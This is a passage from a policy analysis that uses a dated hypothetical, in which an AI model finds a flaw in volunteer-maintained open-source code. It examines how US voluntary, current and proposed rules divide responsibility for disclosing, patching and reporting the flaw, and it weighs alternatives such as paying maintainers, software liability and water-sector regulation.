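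Congress could also legislate through the annual defence authorisation bill, which passes almost every year and often includes unrelated measures. The AI proposals with the most visible support are restrictions on chip exports to China, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both want in the final bill. Those restrictions would not require anyone to report or fix flaws. The House version would also renew the 2015 information-sharing law, which matters more directly to companies that find flaws.

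Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership, and the testing bill he is drafting would let states go further than federal law. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority. Several committees could also claim jurisdiction over parts of a broad bill.

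Democrats also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats hold 259 House seats, so they would need at least 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate.

Trump could also block a bill at the end of this Congress without formally vetoing it. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress sends him one after about 22 December, its term will end before the ten days are up, and the bill will die unless he signs it, with no chance for Congress to override him.

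Attaching a measure to the defence bill would make a veto politically harder, but still possible. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated disputes, and Congress overrode him about a week later. He could object again over the chip provisions, since his administration has allowed some chip sales to China.

Trump opposes AI regulation, including many state laws, and he signed an order against those laws in December 2025. He might therefore be more likely to sign a bill that overrides state laws. Trahan's revision would give up much of that advantage to win over Democrats such as Lieu, who would reject a federal ceiling. She could probably pass it in the new House without Obernolte, but she would still need Republicans in the Senate, and many more of them if Trump vetoed it.

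## How would each arrangement divide responsibility for the same flaw?

CISA's directives and federal contract terms set deadlines for agencies and their cloud providers. Compulsory review would give the AI developer a new duty. But none of these measures would require anyone to write a patch for volunteer-maintained software, or require a small private water utility to install one. A hypothetical case with dates shows where these gaps occur.

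### A hypothetical flaw

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased frontier model in March 2027. The model finds a flaw in an open-source library, shared code that many programs use. Two unpaid volunteers maintain the library. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a machine without a password, and an attacker can automate every step.

Three organisations run the library on machines that outsiders can reach. A federal civilian agency has it on a web server, and a cloud provider certified by FedRAMP has it in a service sold to agencies. A privately owned water utility serving 2,500 people has it in a control system bought from a supplier, and the utility cannot replace the library on its own.

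- **1 March:** the model finds the flaw in the developer's own tests.
- **8 March:** the developer tells the volunteers.
- **31 March:** the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners.
- **12 April:** the volunteers publish a patch and a CVE record.
- **19 April:** attackers use the flaw to break into the cloud provider and the water utility.
- **20 April:** CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog.
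- **17 May:** the supplier releases an update for the utility's control system.

In the table, the voluntary system means the June order's testing framework, coordinated disclosure and Gold Eagle. Current rules add BOD 26-04 and federal contract and certification terms. Proposed rules add the American AI Security Act, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and CISA's unfinished incident-reporting rule under the 2022 law. The table assumes all of these are in force by March 2027, which is very unlikely for the two bills.

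| Step | Voluntary system | Current rules | Proposed rules | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Developer may give officials access from 1 March | Same | Developer must give the NSA access before release; the review ends by 31 March, or 30 April if extended | Developer and government |
| **Release decision** | Developer decides | Same | Developer must first carry out any NSA recommendations | Developer, through delay |
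| **Disclosure** | Developer may tell the volunteers | Same | Same, unless the NSA recommends it or the developer's own framework promises it | Users, if nobody tells the volunteers |
| **Writing the patch** | Volunteers or anyone else may write it, with no deadline | Same | Same | Volunteers, in unpaid time |
| **Installing the patch** | All three operators may install it, with no set date | Agency must by 15 April; provider must fix or shield its federal service; utility may act | Same as current rules | Each operator; the provider could also lose its certification |
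| **Responding to exploitation** | Victims may investigate and report | Agency must patch and check any machine still vulnerable by 23 April; provider must tell CISA and its agency customers; utility may report | Provider must also report under the 2022 law by 22 April; developer must report if its model was involved in a critical safety incident; utility may report | Victims and their customers |

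### What the added rules change

The agency gains the clearest duty. Under the voluntary system, it would still have a general legal duty to protect its systems, but no deadline for this flaw. BOD 26-04 gives it three days from 12 April, provided CISA publishes its answers on automation and impact that day. If the agency is late, it must explain why but pays no fine. IANS Research explains that the agency is also responsible for its data in the cloud, even if FedRAMP has not certified the service.

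An agency that met the directive's deadline would still be exposed for 45 days after the model found the flaw. The directive governs only the last three of those days. During the first 42, the developer prepares its report and the volunteers write the patch.

The cloud provider can meet its duty by making the flaw unreachable from the internet while it works on a full repair. Once attacks begin, it may have even less time. On the evening of 25 February, *Emergency* (2026), a FedRAMP notice about flaws in Cisco networking equipment, gave every provider in FedRAMP's marketplace until 5 p.m. on 27 February to complete a set of actions and report back. CISA had set the deadline. A similar order on 20 April would give the hypothetical provider until 22 April. These terms protect the provider's federal service. If it runs the same library for a private hospital, its contract with the hospital may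 be the only source of a deadline.

The proposed review would affect the model's release more than the handling of the flaw. If the NSA took its extension, trusted partners might not get the model until 30 April, 11 days after the attack. However, the developer would have to give the NSA information about its safety tests, so the agency might learn of the flaw. It could then recommend that the developer tell the volunteers, which would in effect make disclosure a condition of release. If the NSA instead recommended waiting for a patch, the developer's launch would depend on how quickly the two volunteers could write one.

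The FRONTIER Act would probably not require a report in this case. Attackers could have worked out the flaw by comparing the library's code before and after the patch, without using the developer's model.

The 2022 law has a better chance of applying by then. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), CISA had submitted its final rule to the White House for review by 1 October, and the rule will probably take effect in early 2027. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November. The proposed version would cover the cloud provider because it supplies services to the federal government, according to CISA's *What Would Be a Covered Entity Under CIRCIA* (2024).

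The water utility would not have to report the attack, because the proposal covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and this one serves 2,500. A larger utility might also avoid reporting if a town owned it, because the 2022 law prohibits CISA from enforcing the reporting duty against state and local governments. AMWA, an association of metropolitan water agencies, notes that water groups have asked CISA to confirm that publicly owned systems are exempt. CISA could therefore learn of the attack from the cloud provider without hearing from the utility.

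### The steps nobody has to take

The developer has no general duty to report the flaw to the volunteers, and the volunteers have no duty to fix it if the developer does report it. They gave their code away, almost certainly under a licence that disclaims any warranty, and can stop maintaining it whenever they like. Their only deadline is one the developer chooses. Under Anthropic's 135-day limit, for example, the flaw could stay confidential until 21 July.

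Someone else could write the patch, since open-source licences let anyone change the code. The cloud provider has engineers and a strong commercial reason to help. But it has no duty to help, and it probably does not know about the flaw during the embargo.

The supplier of the control system has to put the repaired library into its own product, test the result and send it to customers. In this case that takes five weeks, and no federal rule limits how long it can take. The utility can't install an update before 17 May, four weeks after the attack.

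A water utility could disconnect its control system from the internet, as federal agencies advised after attacks on water systems in the summer of 2026, but it is not required to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, has no clear power to impose broad cybersecurity rules, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). The EPA can make some utilities assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and it can act on critical flaws in an emergency. In 2023 it tried to strengthen security by reinterpreting its existing regulations, but it withdrew the new interpretation after legal challenges.

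The hypothetical utility is typical in size. According to Kramer and colleagues, about 45,000 of the country's roughly 50,000 water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Most Americans get their water from the larger systems, so a rule that applies only above that size protects most of the population but leaves out nine in ten systems.

Something close to the last step of this case has already happened. *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes an attack on Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people. Hackers shut down the control system for its treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water while they restored it, which took hours. Attackers hit at least 30 systems in 12 states that summer. They used well-known weaknesses with simple fixes, so the attacks are evidence of utilities' poor defenses, not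 of what AI models can find.

### If the model is foreign or open-weight

A Chinese company that built the model and offered it only through its own website would have little reason to join the American testing framework. A US review law might matter to the company if it wanted American customers, but American officials would struggle to enforce the law against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

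The company could still tell the volunteers, but it might have to tell its own government first. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. If the company used the library in a network product, the ministry could know of the flaw by 3 March, five days before the volunteers.

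If the developer instead published the model's weights on 31 March, anyone could use the model to search the library for flaws during the 12 days before a patch existed. The White House framework would reportedly not cover an open-weight model, even one from an American company. A compulsory review could delay publication if Congress included open-weight models, but nobody could recall the weights once they were published.

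The duties to install the patch would stay the same, since they don't depend on who found the flaw or how. This makes them more dependable than testing agreements when the model's developer is out of reach, but they can't start until a patch exists.

### If the developer refuses to cooperate

If the American developer declined government testing and told nobody about the flaw, it would not break any law specific to AI under the voluntary system and current rules. The volunteers would learn of the flaw only when someone else found it.

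If attackers found the flaw first and struck on 19 April, the agency would have no patch to install. CISA could order agencies to disconnect affected servers or take other protective steps, and FedRAMP could pass similar instructions to cloud providers, but the utility would get only advice. All three would depend on the volunteers, who would have to start writing a patch during the attack instead of on 8 March.

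Under compulsory review, a developer that refused to submit its model could not lawfully release it, and so could not sell it. This restriction would not affect a developer that used the model only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, but one flaw in one library would rarely qualify.

A developer could also hand over the model but leave the flaw out of its account of the tests. The NSA might find the flaw itself, or it might spend its 30 days searching other software. If it did find the flaw, the government would have to decide, normally through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to tell the volunteers.

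Officials could also respond to a refusal with export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026. That might keep the model off the market, but the flaw would remain in the library.

### Paying maintainers

Money would help most between 8 March and 12 April, while the volunteers fit the work around their jobs. If a project falls behind by 35 flaws a month and each takes eight hours to fix, clearing them takes another 280 hours a month. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $28,000 a month. Two volunteers could not pay that, but it is a small amount for the companies that depend on a popular library.

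The best-known precedent is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. When a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public in April 2014, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies then paid for two full-time developers through the Linux Foundation, and the project published a security policy later that year. This is encouraging, but OpenSSL is one famous project that received help after a disaster, and an obscure library with the same flaw might never attract a sponsor.

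The government currently favours finding vulnerabilities over repairing them in its funding. In the June order, the White House told its budget office to look for grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, but the order has no matching instruction for maintainers who repair them.

The main objection is that payment does not by itself create responsibility. A sponsor could solve this with a contract, for instance by paying the volunteers to fix serious flaws within 14 days. In the hypothetical case, the patch would then come out on 22 March, three weeks sooner. But some volunteers would refuse because they do not want a second job with deadlines.

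A faster patch might not protect the utility either. If attackers learned of the flaw from the patch and again needed a week, they would strike on 29 March. The supplier would still need five weeks, so its update would not be ready until 26 April. The agency and the cloud provider would gain three weeks of protection, but the utility would be attacked three weeks earlier.

### Making software sellers liable

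Congress could instead make companies that sell software liable when they fail to take reasonable care. The Biden administration proposed this in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but Congress did not pass such a law. The proposal included legal protection for companies that followed good development practices. The administration wanted to place responsibility on companies able to prevent harm rather than on open-source developers whose code ends up in commercial products.

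In the hypothetical case, this approach would put pressure on the control-system supplier, which chose the library and charged for the product, rather than on the volunteers. The supplier's contract probably limits what the utility can recover now. Even large customers face such limits. After a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airlines in July 2024, Delta estimated its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions.

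Evidence on whether liability would make software safer is thin. The European Union's revised product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will soon provide some. They treat software as a product but exempt open-source software developed outside commercial activity. They compensate individuals, not companies, so a resident made ill by unsafe water might have a claim, but a utility with a ruined control system would not.

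The strongest objection is that a supplier could meet the standard of care and the utility could still be attacked. If the law gave suppliers 14 days to update their products after a library released a fix, the supplier would have until 26 April, a week after the attack on 19 April. A shorter limit would push suppliers to release poorly tested updates for machines that control pumps and chemicals. Liability might do more good if it covered design choices, such as selling a control system that accepts connections from the open internet by default. Suppliers would probably pass on some of the cost, and they might stop supporting older products that small utilities still use.

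### Rules from sector regulators

A sector regulator can reach the operator directly. The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (S. 5368) would give EPA that role for water. Democratic Senators Adam Schiff of California and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced the bill in August, and it went to the Environment and Public Works Committee.

The Senate bill would let EPA assess water systems and require them to correct significant vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*. EPA would also write tiered standards that give small systems more flexibility. The bill would extend federal incident reporting to publicly owned utilities, closing the gap that the 2022 law leaves for town-owned systems.

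The summer's attacks are good evidence for basic rules but weaker evidence for patching deadlines, since disconnecting control systems and setting better passwords would have stopped many of them. The electricity industry already has patching deadlines, but slow ones. Its mandatory standards give operators of important systems up to 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan. If the first period began with the supplier's update on 17 May, the hypothetical utility could wait until 26 July, 14 weeks after the attack.

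Republicans and water groups have long fought federal mandates, Willson reports. The industry's position is nonetheless closer to the bill's than that history suggests. The American Water Works Association, the main professional body for the sector, supports national minimum requirements as long as they are not the same for every utility (AWWA, 2026). It has asked Congress to consider H.R. 2594, under which an independent organisation overseen by EPA would develop the requirements (AWWA).

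The main objection is cost, which falls hardest on small systems. A $100,000 annual security contract would cost each household $100 a year at a utility serving 1,000 households, but 25 cents at one serving 400,000. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican who chairs the committee considering the bill, called the attacks frightening but argued that utilities need more resources.

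The bill includes money, but accounts differ on how much. MeriTalk reports an extra $300 million a year through two federal loan funds, one for drinking water and one for wastewater, while Kramer and colleagues give $600 million. They may differ on whether each fund gets $300 million or the two share it. Spread evenly over 50,000 drinking water systems, $300 million comes to $6,000 each, which would not pay for one technician. EPA would have to concentrate the money on the neediest systems, and the rest would still find it hard to follow a rule that covered them.

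### Sharing defensive models

Under the June order, small operators would instead get help obtaining defensive tools, including covered frontier models. Such a model could search a utility's network for exposed machines and explain which ones to disconnect.

Small utilities may not have anyone to run the model. They typically have one to three technical employees who cover several jobs, according to Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official quoted in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Even if the model identified the flawed library in the control system, the utility would still have to wait for the supplier's update. Wider access also creates more chances for someone to steal an account and use the model in an attack.

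Sending people to help seems more promising. Project Watershed 250, which the National Cyber Director and the governor of Texas launched on 31 August, offers water utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs. It is too new to show whether the repairs last. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators also want CISA to keep a dedicated cybersecurity adviser in every state and territory. But the average state has about 900 small water systems, and its adviser would also have to help hospitals and local governments.

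AWWA also supports adding cybersecurity to the Agriculture Department's Circuit Rider Program, which sends travelling specialists to rural water systems. In the hypothetical case, one of these specialists could have taken the control system off the internet in February, before the model found anything.
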